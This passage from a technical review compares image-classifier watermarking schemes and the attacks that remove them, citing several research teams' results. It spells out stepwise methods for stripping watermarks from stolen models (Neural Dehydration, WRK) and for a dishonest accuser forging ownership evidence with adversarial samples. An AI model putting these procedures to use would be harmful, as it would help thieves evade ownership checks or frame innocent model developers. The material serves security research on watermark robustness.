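Wen and colleagues reran the entangled mark on CIFAR-10, using code from GitHub, to compare it with their own mark. They attacked both the marked model and an extracted copy of it. The table shows the success rates and those of two older marks, a visible pattern and the abstract images of Adi and colleagues.

| Mark | Before attack | After fine-tuning | After transfer to CIFAR-100 | After pruning |
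|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled, marked model | 87.41% | 95.98% | 63.73% | 41.71% |
| Entangled, extracted copy | 75.43% | 16.14% | 8.89% | 58.22% |
| Visible pattern | 100.0% | 89.00% | 70.0% | 89.32% |
| Abstract images | 100.0% | 84.21% | 41.0% | 74.56% |

In the marked model, fine-tuning on ordinary images raised the success rate of the entangled mark from 87.41% to 95.98%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the mark shares features with the normal task, so training on task data strengthens both. The formula for a single training step predicts the same effect. But the other marks started at 100%, so their success rates could not rise.

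By contrast, fine-tuning cut the extracted copy's watermark success rate from 75.43% to 16.14%, although the copy had learned the mark from the same victim model. This may be because the copy never trained with the entangling term and so represents the mark differently. If so, the protection against fine-tuning helps against a thief who takes the weights, but much less against one who steals the model through queries, which is the threat Jia and colleagues designed the scheme to address.

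The entangled mark also did poorly against pruning. After Wen and colleagues deleted 80% of the weights, its success rate was 41.71%, the lowest of the five older marks they tested, whereas Jia and colleagues had presented resistance to pruning as one of its strengths. Both findings could be true, because a mark with that success rate is still easy to detect, and removing the rest of it might have ruined the model. Wen and colleagues compared only the success rates of the rival marks after each attack, without the accuracy left in each model, so their tests can't show how much removing a mark reduces accuracy.

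### Eight defences against backdoors

Xiao and colleagues tested eight existing defences against malicious backdoors on the entangled mark before presenting their own removal attack, and they report accuracy after each attack. They assumed the thief had 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 2,500 images, and where possible limited the loss of accuracy to two percentage points. They repeated the tests on an extracted copy and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the thief had 10% of the training data.

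Each cell in the table gives the mark's success rate, followed by the model's accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, marked model | CIFAR-10, extracted copy | ImageNette, marked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.88% / 91.98% | 99.65% / 89.15% | 99.95% / 86.42% |
| Neural Cleanse | Found no trigger | 96.67% / 88.99% | 99.61% / 84.76% |
| I-BAU | 99.97% / 90.35% | 99.15% / 88.35% | 99.12% / 86.28% |
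| CLP | 95.60% / 90.17% | 99.98% / 68.33% | 98.75% / 85.89% |
| Fine-pruning | 99.99% / 89.92% | 81.67% / 87.75% | 98.72% / 84.52% |
| Attention distillation | 99.98% / 91.80% | 99.58% / 87.46% | 98.56% / 84.39% |
| BTI-DBF | 12.65% / 90.21% | 10.21% / 87.05% | 92.59% / 85.92% |
| SEAM | 22.89% / 90.49% | 10.23% / 88.57% | 99.22% / 83.25% |
| FST | 23.55% / 89.96% | 5.31% / 87.25% | 69.14% / 84.03% |

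On CIFAR-10, five of the eight earlier methods failed to remove entangled watermarks. Neural Cleanse found no suspicious class to work on, and four others left the mark above 95%. BTI-DBF, SEAM and FST removed most or all of it while lowering accuracy by 1.5 to 2.0 points. Xiao and colleagues write in their introduction that the eight methods "fail against entangled watermarks", but they later name BTI-DBF and FST as exceptions, and their abstract makes the milder claim that entanglement weakens existing methods.

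An unmarked model gave the owner's label for 17.53% of these samples, so BTI-DBF left no usable evidence. SEAM and FST left the rate five or six points above the unmarked model's, and an owner would need well over a hundred queries to detect the difference. In the extracted copy, all three methods pushed the rate below that of an unmarked model, and SEAM lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

The SEAM figure for the marked CIFAR-10 model is less certain than the others. It varied by up to 13 points between runs, and Xiao and colleagues report identical accuracy and success rates elsewhere for adversarial training, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

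The successful methods change the network more drastically than ordinary fine-tuning. SEAM, short for selective amnesia, trains the network on randomly labelled images so that it forgets a great deal, then restores the task with correct labels. The random labels create large residuals, so the network should forget a mark that shares features with the task along with the task itself. FST resets the last layer and fine-tunes the network with a penalty on similarity between the layer's new and old weights.

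BTI-DBF's success on CIFAR-10 is harder to reconcile with the theory. The method first identifies the features that the network needs for ordinary inputs, then looks for a trigger that acts on the remaining ones. Entanglement is supposed to leave no such separate features. Since the method worked, the network presumably still represented the mark and the task differently enough for the search to use the difference.

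The same experiments included a backdoor that blends a faint pattern into the image, with no training term to entangle it. On CIFAR-10, the three methods that defeated the entangled mark were less effective against this backdoor. BTI-DBF left it at 77.96%, SEAM at 87.64% and FST at 57.51%, with accuracy losses of one to two points. On ImageNette, SEAM and FST were more effective against the blended backdoor, cutting it to 19.66% and 6.35% respectively, while the entangled mark stayed at 99.22% and 69.14%.

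The entangled mark did well on ImageNette, as it had on ImageNet. Larger images may make a difference, but the networks also differed, and on ImageNette the thief had fewer than 1,000 images. The attacks were limited in how much accuracy they could lose, so their failure doesn't show how much accuracy a more determined thief would have to give up.

Xiao and colleagues also ran the eight methods on MEA-Defender, the mark that Lv and colleagues build from halves of two training images. On CIFAR-10, FST, an existing method, removed nearly all of the mark, reducing its success rate from 96.50% to 6.78%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 85.93% to 86.08%.

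### The same attack on a stamp and an entangled mark

In *Neural Dehydration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) compare an entangled mark with an ordinary one under the same attack, which is the comparison most relevant to removal cost. They tested ten marks, including the entangled mark and a stamp that works in much the same way but without the entangling term.

Their own attack needs the weights but no knowledge of the marking scheme. It works in four steps:

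1. For each class, the thief starts with a batch of artificial images and adjusts the pixels until the network assigns them to that class. Further terms keep the images reasonably smooth and their internal statistics close to those the network recorded in training.
2. The thief adds noise to these images and to the weights. If one class keeps its label much more reliably than the rest, it is probably the owner's target class.
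3. The thief sorts the reconstructed images of that class by how strongly they activate the neurons that respond most consistently across the batch. The top half stand in for ordinary members of the class and the bottom half for watermark samples.
4. The thief fine-tunes the network for ten epochs. The stand-ins for watermark samples get random wrong labels, while the stand-ins for ordinary images keep the target label. Any real images the thief has go into the training too.

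This resembles the attack that the training-step formula suggested, except that Lu and colleagues reconstructed the necessary inputs from the network itself. For the entangled mark, many of these images contained white patches like the owner's trigger.

Lu and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse, an older trigger search, and ran it on the same network. They gave it the target class, but retraining against the triggers it found left about 97% of the mark. Entanglement hid the mark from this search, as Jia and colleagues reported, but the information was still in the weights.

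Lu and colleagues present success rates on a scale that Lukas and colleagues devised to compare marks with different thresholds. If *x* is the plain success rate and θ is the threshold, the rescaled rate is

*S* = (0.5*x* + 0.5 − θ)/(1 − θ)

Rescaling always puts the threshold at 50%, so a score just below 50% can mean that none of the mark is left. For the entangled mark on CIFAR-10, the threshold θ before rescaling is 4.5%, and a rescaled rate of 47.6% corresponds to a plain rate of zero. The table converts the rates back to plain ones. The thief had 1,000 correctly labelled images, or 2% of the training set, except in the pruning attack, which needs none.

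| Method | Stamp: accuracy | Stamp: success rate | Entangled: accuracy | Entangled: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.8% | 100% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Pruning 80% of weights | 81.5% | 61% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 86.4% | 1% | 88.9% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning at a high learning rate | 85.5% | 4% | 86.9% | 64% |
| Strong regularization | 60.3% | 100% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Distraction | 87.4% | 6% | 85.8% | 9% |
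| Laundering | 91.1% | 7% | 91.1% | 43% |
| Neural Dehydration | 93.1% | 3% | 93.3% | 0% |

Distraction fine-tunes the network with extra images meant to draw its attention away from the mark. Laundering reconstructs triggers, resets the neurons they activate and retrains the network.

Entanglement helped against several of the older methods. Fine-pruning and fine-tuning at a high learning rate nearly erased the stamp but left about half of the entangled mark. None of the six older methods brought the entangled mark below its threshold while keeping 90% of the original accuracy, the standard that Lu and colleagues set. Strong regularization removed the entangled mark completely but reduced accuracy to 68.2%.

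The entangled mark lost its advantage under Neural Dehydration. The attack removed both the entangled mark and the stamp, and the model lost 0.7 points of accuracy each time. If tying the mark to the task made it harder to remove without losing accuracy, removing the entangled mark should have lowered accuracy more than removing the stamp.

Accuracy losses across the ten marks depended more on how the owner had labelled the samples. Removing any of the five marks with a single target class, which include the entangled one, lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points. For the other five, the loss ranged from 1.1 to 7.9 points and was highest for the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, which have no connection to the task. When the samples have many different labels, the thief can't concentrate on one class and has to make the model unlearn reconstructed images from all of them, some of which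 contain features the task needs.

The thief needed very little data. With 2,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 images in place of real task data, the attack reduced the entangled mark to about 4%, just under its threshold, and left accuracy at 92.6%. With no data at all, it reduced the mark to about 1% and accuracy to 90.7%. On the CIFAR-100 task, it removed the mark completely and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The owner had already lost far more accuracy by using the entangled mark, since the CIFAR-100 model with that mark was 67.7% accurate, against 76.3% for the one with the stamp.

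An owner can resist the attack to some extent by training on more watermark samples, which makes it harder to separate the reconstructed images into ordinary and marked ones. None of the entangled mark survived with 100 samples, while about 61% survived with 5,000, but the model marked with 5,000 samples was only 89.4% accurate before the attack. Lu and colleagues point out that a thief with some data could get around this defence by skipping the sorting step.

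### Why results for one mark differ so much

These studies all tried to reproduce the scheme of Jia and colleagues, but they don't all describe the same mark. The table compares how well each study's mark carried over to extracted copies on CIFAR-10.

| Study | Success rate in marked model | Success rate in copy |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 25.74% | 18.74% |
| Lu and colleagues | 100% | About 24% |
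| Wen and colleagues | 87.41% | 75.43% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 99.88% | 99.65% |

Part of the gap arises because Jia and colleagues subtracted the clean-model rate from the copy's rate, while Xiao and colleagues did not. Subtracting Xiao and colleagues' clean-model rate of 17.53% would lower their result from 99.65% to about 82%, which still leaves more than 60 points unexplained.

A larger part probably comes from how firmly each team embedded the mark. The original victim model started at only 25.74%, so a copy could inherit little of the mark. But firm embedding isn't enough by itself. Lu and colleagues' victim model started at 100%, and a copy made with a third of the training data kept about 24%, similar to the result in the rerun for *T2S*.

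The networks and training recipes also differed. The marked CIFAR-10 model was 85.41% accurate in the original experiments, 91.98% in Xiao and colleagues' experiments and 94.0% in Lu and colleagues'.

The samples also differed. Xiao and colleagues used watermark samples equal to 5% of the training data, which would be 2,500 images, while Lu and colleagues used 100. The high clean-model rate that Xiao and colleagues found also suggests that their samples looked more like the target class. Lu and colleagues set their threshold at 4.5%, which unmarked models rarely exceeded with their samples. If an unmarked network already tends to give the samples the owner's label, the mark should be easier to pass on to a copy.

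Finally, the tests differed in which images the thief used as queries. Jia and colleagues used the victim's own training images. Xiao and colleagues let the thief choose 25,000 queries from a pool that combined a few CIFAR-10 images with many from ImageNet. Varied queries can transfer a watermark to the stolen model better than task data do, as they did for DeepTracer.

None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. This also makes it hard to explain why the removal results differ. When Wen and colleagues deleted 80% of the weights, the mark's success rate fell to 41.71%. Lu and colleagues deleted the same share, but their mark's success rate stayed at 100% and the model lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

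## An attack aimed at entangled marks, and a redesign in reply

Many older removal methods look for something separate from the task, such as quiet neurons or an unusually small trigger, and entanglement makes that harder to find. The Watermark Removal attacK (WRK), built by Xiao and colleagues, exploits the fact that owners usually make watermark samples by altering an ordinary image and giving it a new label, so it doesn't look for the mark. On CIFAR-10 it removed the mark of Jia and colleagues and lowered accuracy by about half a point. Xiao and colleagues then designed a mark that doesn't use altered images. Their tests of it also help show whether entanglement is what makes a mark last.

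### The boundary between an image and its altered twin

In the marked-digit example, the network classifies a plain 1 as "1" and the same 1 with a white square as "9". If someone gradually faded the square in, the output would have to switch at some level of brightness, so there is a decision boundary between the two images. No training term can remove that boundary, because the two images must get different labels. Entanglement changes how the hidden layers represent the marked digit, but the image itself is still a 1 with a few pixels changed.

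The thief doesn't know what the alteration looks like, so WRK disrupts how the network classifies inputs near ordinary images in general. It heavily changes some of the thief's own task images in directions that increase the network's error, and gives them random labels. It then fine-tunes the network on these images together with unaltered, correctly labeled ones, which maintain its accuracy on the task. The random labels keep the network from giving consistent answers just outside the ordinary data, where the watermark samples are likely to be.

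Adversarial training, a standard way to make networks more robust, also fine-tunes on altered images, but it changes them only slightly and keeps the correct labels, so the decision boundaries hardly move. With ten classes, about 90% of WRK's random labels differ from the network's current prediction, so WRK produces the large residuals that plain fine-tuning lacks.

The attack also resets the last layer, as FST does. This layer maps the features that a marked 1 shares with real 9s to the answer "9". Resetting it weakens that mapping, and training on correctly labelled 9s then rebuilds the part the task needs.

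WRK lets the thief keep the shared features for ordinary images while changing the network's outputs for nearby inputs. High entanglement doesn't prevent this, because a network can still separate similar representations.

### What the thief lost

Xiao and colleagues ran WRK on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The thief had the weights and 5% of the training images, with correct labels. The table includes the blended and composite backdoors for comparison.

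| Mark or backdoor | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled mark | 99.88% | 8.75% | 91.98% | 91.44% |
| MEA-Defender | 96.50% | 7.64% | 85.93% | 85.46% |
| Margin-based mark | 100.00% | 4.00% | 73.77% | 82.50% |
| Blended pattern | 99.95% | 9.80% | 93.55% | 92.40% |
| Composite | 94.79% | 6.00% | 92.51% | 91.82% |

The entangled mark lost about 91 points, while the model lost only 0.54 points of accuracy. The mark ended below the 17.53% rate for a clean model, so the owner had no evidence left. Embedding the mark had already lowered the model's accuracy from 93.55% to 91.98%, nearly three times the drop from removing it.

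The blended pattern is the closest in the table to an ordinary mark, since no training term ties it to the task. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.15 points, about twice as much as removing the entangled mark. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers put the pattern on very few images, which tends to increase its overlap with the task, but the theory predicts that removing the entangled mark would lower accuracy more.

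On ImageNette, WRK reduced the entangled mark from 99.95% to 10.55% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Removing the blended pattern lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, so the larger accuracy loss on ImageNette doesn't look like an effect of entanglement.

The margin-based model gained almost nine points, but we can infer little from this about watermarks in general. Its owner had trained it without data augmentation, the random crops and flips that help a network generalise, and the thief's fine-tuning added them. Any competent retraining might have improved such a weak model.

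Xiao and colleagues write that WRK brings every mark below the rate of an unmarked model. Their figures support this for the entangled and margin-based marks but not for MEA-Defender, which ended at 7.64% against a clean-model rate of 0.96%. The owner's claim still fails, because 7.64% is below the 30% threshold that Lv and colleagues set for MEA-Defender. An ordinary statistical test could tell the two rates apart with about 100 queries, but the remaining responses may not be traces of the mark. Training on random labels scatters the network's answers, and answers spread evenly over ten classes would match the owner's label 10% of the time.

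### Which step does the work

The argument about boundaries explains the entangled mark better than it explains MEA-Defender. Using only the perturbed images cut the entangled mark to 12.30%, below the clean-model rate. The last-layer step alone, which is FST, left it at 23.55%. Against MEA-Defender, FST was the more effective step. It did slightly better than the full attack, whereas the perturbed images alone left 72.15% of the samples working.

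This makes sense given how Lv and colleagues build their samples. Half an airplane joined to half an automobile looks very different from any ordinary photograph, so disturbing the neighbourhood of ordinary photographs may not affect it. Their mark seems to depend more on how the last layer combines the two sets of features. On ImageNette neither step was enough by itself (51.03% and 36.84% remained), but together they reduced MEA-Defender to 3.62%.

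A thief who can't measure the mark may have to give up more accuracy than the table suggests. Across nine versions of the attack, the entangled mark's final success rate ranged from 0.86% to 90.99%, and the thief has no watermark samples to check which version worked. The three versions that disturbed the images most all brought the success rate below 5%, but lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3.8 points. That range is a better estimate of a cautious thief's loss than 0.54 points, which assumes the thief happens to choose well.

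### Other attacks from 2026

Two other teams have since removed the entangled mark by different methods. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, tested ten existing marks on CIFAR-10 against three attacks that reconstruct something like the trigger and train the network to ignore it. Neural Dehydration, which Lu and colleagues designed for watermarks, cut the entangled mark from 100% to 4.67% and accuracy from 93.10% to 92.60%. It removed a text stamp equally well, with a similar accuracy loss of 0.7 points. The other two attacks, MOTH and FeatureRE, were borrowed from work on malicious backdoors, and entanglement again hindered them. MOTH left the entangled mark at 20.67% and the stamp at 6.33%, while FeatureRE left them at 95.33% and 16.67%.

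Qiu and colleagues argue that reconstruction works because a network responds to many rough approximations of the trigger. To measure this, they added random noise to the trigger until the network stopped reliably giving the owner's label. The entangled mark tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 0.39, about the same as the stamp's 0.35. Their remedy doesn't rely on entanglement. They used a plain 6×6-pixel patch as the trigger and trained the network to give the correct label whenever the patch was noisy. The patch's tolerance fell from 0.36 to 0.04, and its success rate stayed above 97% under all three attacks.

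A small foreign patch, with no entangling term, survived an attack that erased the entangled mark. The designers ran these tests themselves and did not test model extraction, which usually erases such patches. But the results show that a mark can resist removal for reasons other than overlap with the task.

The second team, Luan, Tan and colleagues (2026), attacked through queries. In *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*, the thief started with a network that had already learned general visual features from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, then used the victim's top labels to train a simple classifier on those features. Because the features came from elsewhere, the copy did not need to learn the ones the victim had developed for its mark. Lukas and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for why transfer learning removed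 the entangled mark.

MEA-Defender fell from 100% to 2.33%, close to the 1.40% average for unmarked models, and the copy was more accurate than the victim (87.47% against 86.08%). The entangled mark fell from 26.88% to 5.50%, while accuracy rose from 86.10% to 88.74%. The accuracy gains presumably come from the ImageNet photographs, which the victim's owner hadn't used. Isolating the mark's effect would require copying an unmarked model in the same way. Even so, a thief with good pretrained features removed these marks without losing accuracy. The margin-based victim in this test was 87.81% accurate, fourteen points better than the one that WRK improved, which supports the view that WRK improved that model because it was poorly trained.

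### A class in place of a trigger

Xiao and colleagues designed Class-Feature Watermarks to resist their own attack. The owner collects images from many unrelated classes outside the task and trains the network to give them all the same label, one that the task already uses. For CIFAR-10, they used 150 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that don't occur in CIFAR-10. The images form an invented class, with nothing in them to justify the grouping, so an unmarked network should give them many different labels. Because the owner hasn't relabelled any version of a task image, perturbing task images shouldn't expose the mark.

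In choosing foreign images, the scheme goes back to the approach of Adi and colleagues, but it tries to create the missing connection to the task by training. After the network has learned the task and the invented class, the owner fine-tunes it with the loss

*L* = *L*(task and mark) − λ₁ · RepS + λ₂ · CD²

The first part of the loss keeps the network accurate on ordinary data and on the watermark samples. RepS, short for representation similarity, is the cosine between the average representations of the two groups, summed over the later layers. The loss subtracts RepS, so training increases the overlap between the groups' representations. RepS replaces the soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL) of Jia and colleagues, which the researchers found hard to balance against accuracy.

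CD² has a different purpose, which is to keep the watermark samples together when someone trains the network further. Suppose the last layer computes a score *w* · *h* from a sample's features *h*. A thief who trains on ordinary data changes *w* by some amount Δ*w*, which is a weighted sum of the features of ordinary samples. The gap between the scores of two watermark samples then changes by

(*h*₁ − *h*₂) · Δ*w*

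If *h*₁ − *h*₂ is perpendicular to the features of ordinary data, this is zero. The thief can still change both scores, but only by the same amount. CD² therefore penalises differences between watermark samples along the main directions of the ordinary data, which form the columns of a matrix *V*:

CD² = average over pairs of |(*h*ⱼ − *h*ᵢ)*V*|

For example, if ordinary data lies along the first of two features, watermark samples at (0, 0) and (2, 5) have a penalty of 2. Moving the second sample to (0, 5) reduces the penalty to zero, although the samples are still 5 apart. If *V* contained every direction, the penalty would measure the distance between the samples, so the idea depends on keeping only the main directions. The derivation covers a model with one output and fixed gradients, and the researchers apply the result to the last layer of larger networks, one class at a time.

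### Checking for a cluster

The redesign also changes the owner's test. In one experiment with 250 outside images, WRK cut the share that received the owner's label from 100% to 19.60%, a near success for the attack by the usual test. But the images still formed a tight group in the last hidden layer, and the network gave many of them the same new label.

An owner who sees only labels can use this by counting both the original label and the label to which the group tends to move. The clustering rate here is the sum of the two labels' shares. Xiao and colleagues found that the second label is predictable because it is usually the class whose main direction of variation is most nearly opposite to that of the owner's label.

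Clustering rates look better than ordinary success rates because counting two labels out of ten raises the rate expected from random guessing from 10% to 20%. This difference in scoring doesn't explain why the new mark survived, since the entangled mark, scored the same way, fell to 19.89% after WRK, about what guessing would give.

The table gives clustering rates for five tasks. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and DBPedia is a collection of texts in 14 subject categories. MExMI and ActiveThief are extraction attacks that select the queries expected to be most informative. The marked models all started at 100%.

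| Task | Unmarked model | Marked model after WRK | MExMI copy, before and after WRK | ActiveThief copy, before and after WRK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.00% | 96.67% | 94.00% → 79.33% | 88.00% → 74.67% |
| CIFAR-20 | 6.67% | 96.67% | 85.33% → 70.67% | 81.33% → 64.67% |
| ImageNette | 11.35% | 95.33% | 86.67% → 76.67% | 83.33% → 73.33% |
| DBPedia | 15.39% | 94.92% | 97.33% → 88.72% | 94.32% → 80.64% |
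| Speech Commands | 8.66% | 95.33% | 95.00% → 82.12% | 94.00% → 79.35% |

Xiao and colleagues state in their abstract that the mark stays at or above 70.15% after extraction and WRK, but the lowest figure in their results is 64.67%, for the ActiveThief copy on CIFAR-20. That is still almost ten times the rate for an unmarked model, and an owner could prove theft with few queries.

The mark also does well without the new test. After WRK, 65.60% of the samples still received the owner's original label on CIFAR-10 copies, and 56.00% did on CIFAR-20 copies. Counting the second label added about 14 points in each case. The owner's model lost at most 0.35 points of accuracy on four of the tasks, but 2.7 points on ImageNette.

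These results show that the mark survives one attack, but not that removing it would greatly reduce accuracy. WRK lowered the accuracy of the marked models by at most 1.3 points and left the mark in place, so we don't know how much more accuracy they would lose in a successful attack. On the copies, WRK weakened the mark by 9 to 17 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Three of the ten copies became more accurate, including the one with the lowest clustering rate.

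On MExMI copies of the CIFAR-10 model, two older methods damaged the new mark more than WRK did. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF both reduced the clustering rate to 72.67%, compared with 79.33% for WRK. Neural Cleanse lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

### Entanglement or clustering?

The scheme has separate terms for overlap and clustering, so Xiao and colleagues could train CIFAR-10 models with either, both or neither. They also tried the SNNL in place of RepS. The copies in the table were made by extraction, with no removal attack afterwards.

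| Training terms | Entanglement | Accuracy of marked model | Owner's label in copy | Clustering rate in copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.19 | 93.70% | 57.33% | 70.00% |
| SNNL only | 0.85 | 90.13% | 73.33% | 77.33% |
| RepS only | 0.92 | 93.31% | 92.00% | 94.00% |
| CD² only | 0.04 | 93.40% | 68.67% | 84.00% |
| RepS and CD² | 0.75 | 93.26% | 91.33% | 94.00% |

The third row is good evidence that entanglement helps a mark reach a copy. Adding RepS to the plain scheme raised the share of samples with the owner's label from 57.33% to 92.00% without changing the samples. Most of the comparisons between different watermarks can't isolate the effect of entanglement, because the marks differ in many ways at once.

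But the other rows don't fit the idea that entanglement determines how much of the mark survives. With CD² alone, entanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.04, yet more of the mark reached the copy by both measures. The clustering rate was 84.00%, higher than the SNNL model's 77.33%, even though the SNNL model's entanglement was 0.85. The SNNL and RepS models had similar entanglement scores, but the share of samples with the owner's label differed by almost 19 points.

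Part of the difference may come from how entanglement is measured. RepS maximises almost the same quantity that the researchers use to measure it, whereas the SNNL mixes individual points and affects the averages only indirectly. The SNNL model was also over three percentage points less accurate than the others. Whatever the reason, two ways of entangling the same images gave very different results, so a high entanglement score does not guarantee that the mark will survive.

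In the first row, with neither term, the copy still gave the owner's label for 57.33% of the samples, far more than an ordinary foreign mark usually achieves. The original network may have learned to associate unfamiliar pictures in general with the owner's label. The thief's queries included many ImageNet pictures from outside the task, and the answers to those could have passed the mark to the copy, even though the queries and the watermark samples came from different classes. Extracting the same model with CIFAR-10 images alone would test this.

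The evidence suggests that clustering matters more than entanglement for resisting removal, at least under the new ownership test. The researchers credit CD² with raising the clustering rate in copies from 70.00% to 94.00%, but RepS alone produced the same rise. Adding CD² to RepS did make the clusters tighter, cutting the spread of the watermark samples in the copy to about a third. Under removal attacks, models trained with CD² alone kept their clusters even when fewer than 20% of the samples still got the owner's label. RepS alone preserved the original label better but let the clusters disperse. A test based on clustering naturally favours a term that maintains clusters. Still, the CD² clusters survived with almost no entanglement, while the mark of Jia and colleagues failed even though they had trained for entanglement.

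### Training directly for survival

*T2S* describes a way to make a mark transfer without any term for entanglement. The owner rehearses the theft during training. A simulated thief first takes a training step on the victim's answers to ordinary images. The owner then measures how badly the simulated copy responds to the watermark samples and works backwards to find how the victim should change:

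∂*L*/∂*θ*(victim) = ∂*L*/∂*θ*(copy) · ∂*θ*(copy)/∂*θ*(victim)

*L* is the copy's error on the watermark samples, and *θ* is a network's weights. The last factor describes how changing the victim would change the copy, which learns from the victim's answers. The owner updates the victim accordingly and repeats the cycle, with another term to preserve accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, real copies then responded to 99.87% of the samples when the thief saw full probabilities and to 97.56% when the thief saw only top labels. Rehearsal worked for foreign images, mixtures of two training images and stamped images. Without it, all three kinds of mark largely disappeared from the copies. The kind of sample therefore mattered much less than how the model was trained. Rehearsal may itself increase overlap inside the network, which the experiments didn't measure, but the owner doesn't have to aim for overlap.

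In the same experiments, the apparent benefit of entanglement depended heavily on the thief's queries. In copies made with Knockoff and full probabilities, the entangled mark reached 15.00%, against 1.20% for an ordinary stamp. In copies made with DFME's synthetic queries, the two were nearly equal, at 87.40% for the entangled mark and 84.80% for the stamp.

Even the rehearsed mark weakened when the copy was trained on correct labels as well as the victim's answers. In one test, a smaller network trained this way responded to 73.87% of the samples on average, with large differences between runs. Its accuracy was 90.18%, slightly above the victim's 89.54%.

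### Attacks that nobody has tried on the new mark

The evidence for Class-Feature Watermarks comes mainly from the team that designed them. The main comparisons by Qiu and colleagues, by Luan and colleagues, and in *T2S* don't include the scheme. The designers tested it on several architectures and against many removal methods, but those methods were built for other kinds of mark. WRK in particular disturbs the surroundings of task images, where the new scheme deliberately puts nothing.

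A thief who knew the design could collect varied pictures from outside the task and retrain the network to stop treating them as a group, while using correctly labelled task images to preserve its accuracy. The owner's choice of images is secret, so the thief's set wouldn't match it. But the mark already passes to copies through queries from other classes, which suggests that the network's response to the owner's images extends to pictures it has never seen. If so, the thief might disrupt that response without finding the owner's images. Ordinary users might never notice, because they mostly submit pictures that belong to the task.

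## False ownership claims and filtered verification queries

A watermark is evidence of theft only if independently trained models don't show it, a property Lukas and colleagues call integrity. Suppose an owner used real 9s, labelled "9", as watermark samples. A thief couldn't remove that mark without ruining the digit classifier, but every independently trained classifier would show it too, so it wouldn't be evidence of theft. Lukas and colleagues also point out that robustness alone is trivial to achieve for a mark that is either present or absent, because a test that finds the mark in every model would satisfy it. Tying a mark closely to the task can make independently trained models more likely to show it.

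### How often innocent models match

In experiments by Xiao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, unmarked models gave the owner's label for 17.53% of the entangled mark's samples. Other teams found lower rates for the same design. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested several independent models and reported a highest rate of 1.8% on CIFAR-10 and 12.0% on ten classes of ImageNet.

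Lukas and colleagues' detection thresholds for this mark differ in a similar way, at 5.18% on CIFAR-10 and 16.38% on ImageNet. The ImageNet threshold is surprisingly high, since a random guess among 1,000 classes would match the owner's label only 0.1% of the time. This is probably because an unmarked network can easily confuse their source class, tiger sharks, with their target class, hammerheads.

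The clean-model rate rises when samples resemble the *target class*, the class that the entangled mark is meant to overlap with, but resemblance to task data in general doesn't seem to cause the problem. Xiao and colleagues found a rate of only 0.96% for MEA-Defender, whose samples consist entirely of task images. Half an airplane joined to half an automobile looks nothing like a bird, so an unmarked model is unlikely to label it "bird".

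An optional step in Jia and colleagues' scheme shows the conflict. After adding the trigger, the owner can alternate between two kinds of adjustment to the samples' pixels. One lowers an unmarked model's confidence in the target class, which guards against false claims. The other increases the samples' overlap with the target class, which makes them easier to entangle. Jia and colleagues use more adjustments of the first kind. An owner who favoured the second would probably get a mark that is easier to embed but weaker as evidence.

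### An honest owner with the wrong baseline

Jia and colleagues treat the chance rate as a conservative upper limit for innocent models, and they often saw much lower rates. An owner who relies on that limit with less suitable samples can accuse the wrong people.

Suppose the owner sends 100 watermark samples to a ten-class model and assumes that an innocent model would match 10% of them. At that rate, 16 or more matches would occur about 4% of the time, so 16 matches count as proof at the 5% level. But an innocent model with a true rate of 17.53% would reach 16 matches about 70% of the time. Sending more queries makes a false accusation more likely. With 1,000 queries, the owner needs 117 matches, and the same innocent model would average 175, so the owner would almost certainly accuse it.

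The owner can avoid the mistake by measuring the baseline match rate on independently trained models. Xiao and colleagues' extracted copies matched more than 99% of the samples, so even a baseline of 17.53% would leave no doubt that they were copies. The baseline matters more once a thief has weakened the mark. To have a 90% chance of identifying a copy that still matches 25% of the samples, testing at the 5% level, the owner needs about 50 queries if innocent models match 10%, but about 250 if they match 17.53%.

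Samples that are very unlike the task data can also lead to false claims, because an unmarked network may happen to put them in the same class. Xiao and colleagues warn of this for Class-Feature Watermarks, their scheme that groups foreign images into an invented class. They therefore score how close the foreign images are to the task data, from 0 to 1, and allow an ownership claim only if the score is above 0.98.

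### A dishonest accuser

Liu and colleagues studied an accuser who prepares samples to implicate other people's models. The samples are adversarial examples, which are images with small, calculated changes that make a network mislabel them. The accuser doesn't need to train a watermark into any model. An adversarial example made for one network often fools others trained for the same task, so it can work against a model the accuser has never seen.

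For the entangled scheme, the attack goes as follows:

1. The accuser trains a model on data similar to the suspect's, along with several extra models for the same task.
2. The accuser picks a source class and a target class and adds a trigger to some source images, as an honest owner would.
3. The accuser adjusts the pixels of each image until all these models tend to give it the target label.
4. The accuser publishes a timestamped commitment to the samples and waits for a rival to release a model.

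In the third step, the accuser looks for an image *x* that minimises

*L*(*F*ₐ(*x*), *t*) + average over extra models *F* of *L*(*F*(*x*), *t*)

Here *F*ₐ is the accuser's main model, *t* is the target label, and *L* is the classification error. Including the extra models favours changes that also work on unfamiliar networks. Liu and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, so people could still easily recognise the pictures.

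The commitment doesn't protect the rival, because the accuser prepares samples that should work against any later model for the task.

The table gives results for the entangled scheme. The two middle columns come from honest watermark samples and show where a judge might set the threshold. Liu and colleagues got the rates for stolen copies by fine-tuning the marked model on its own answers. The last column gives the rate at which an independent model matched the accuser's samples. The ranges cover cases where the two sides used the same architecture, the same training data or neither.

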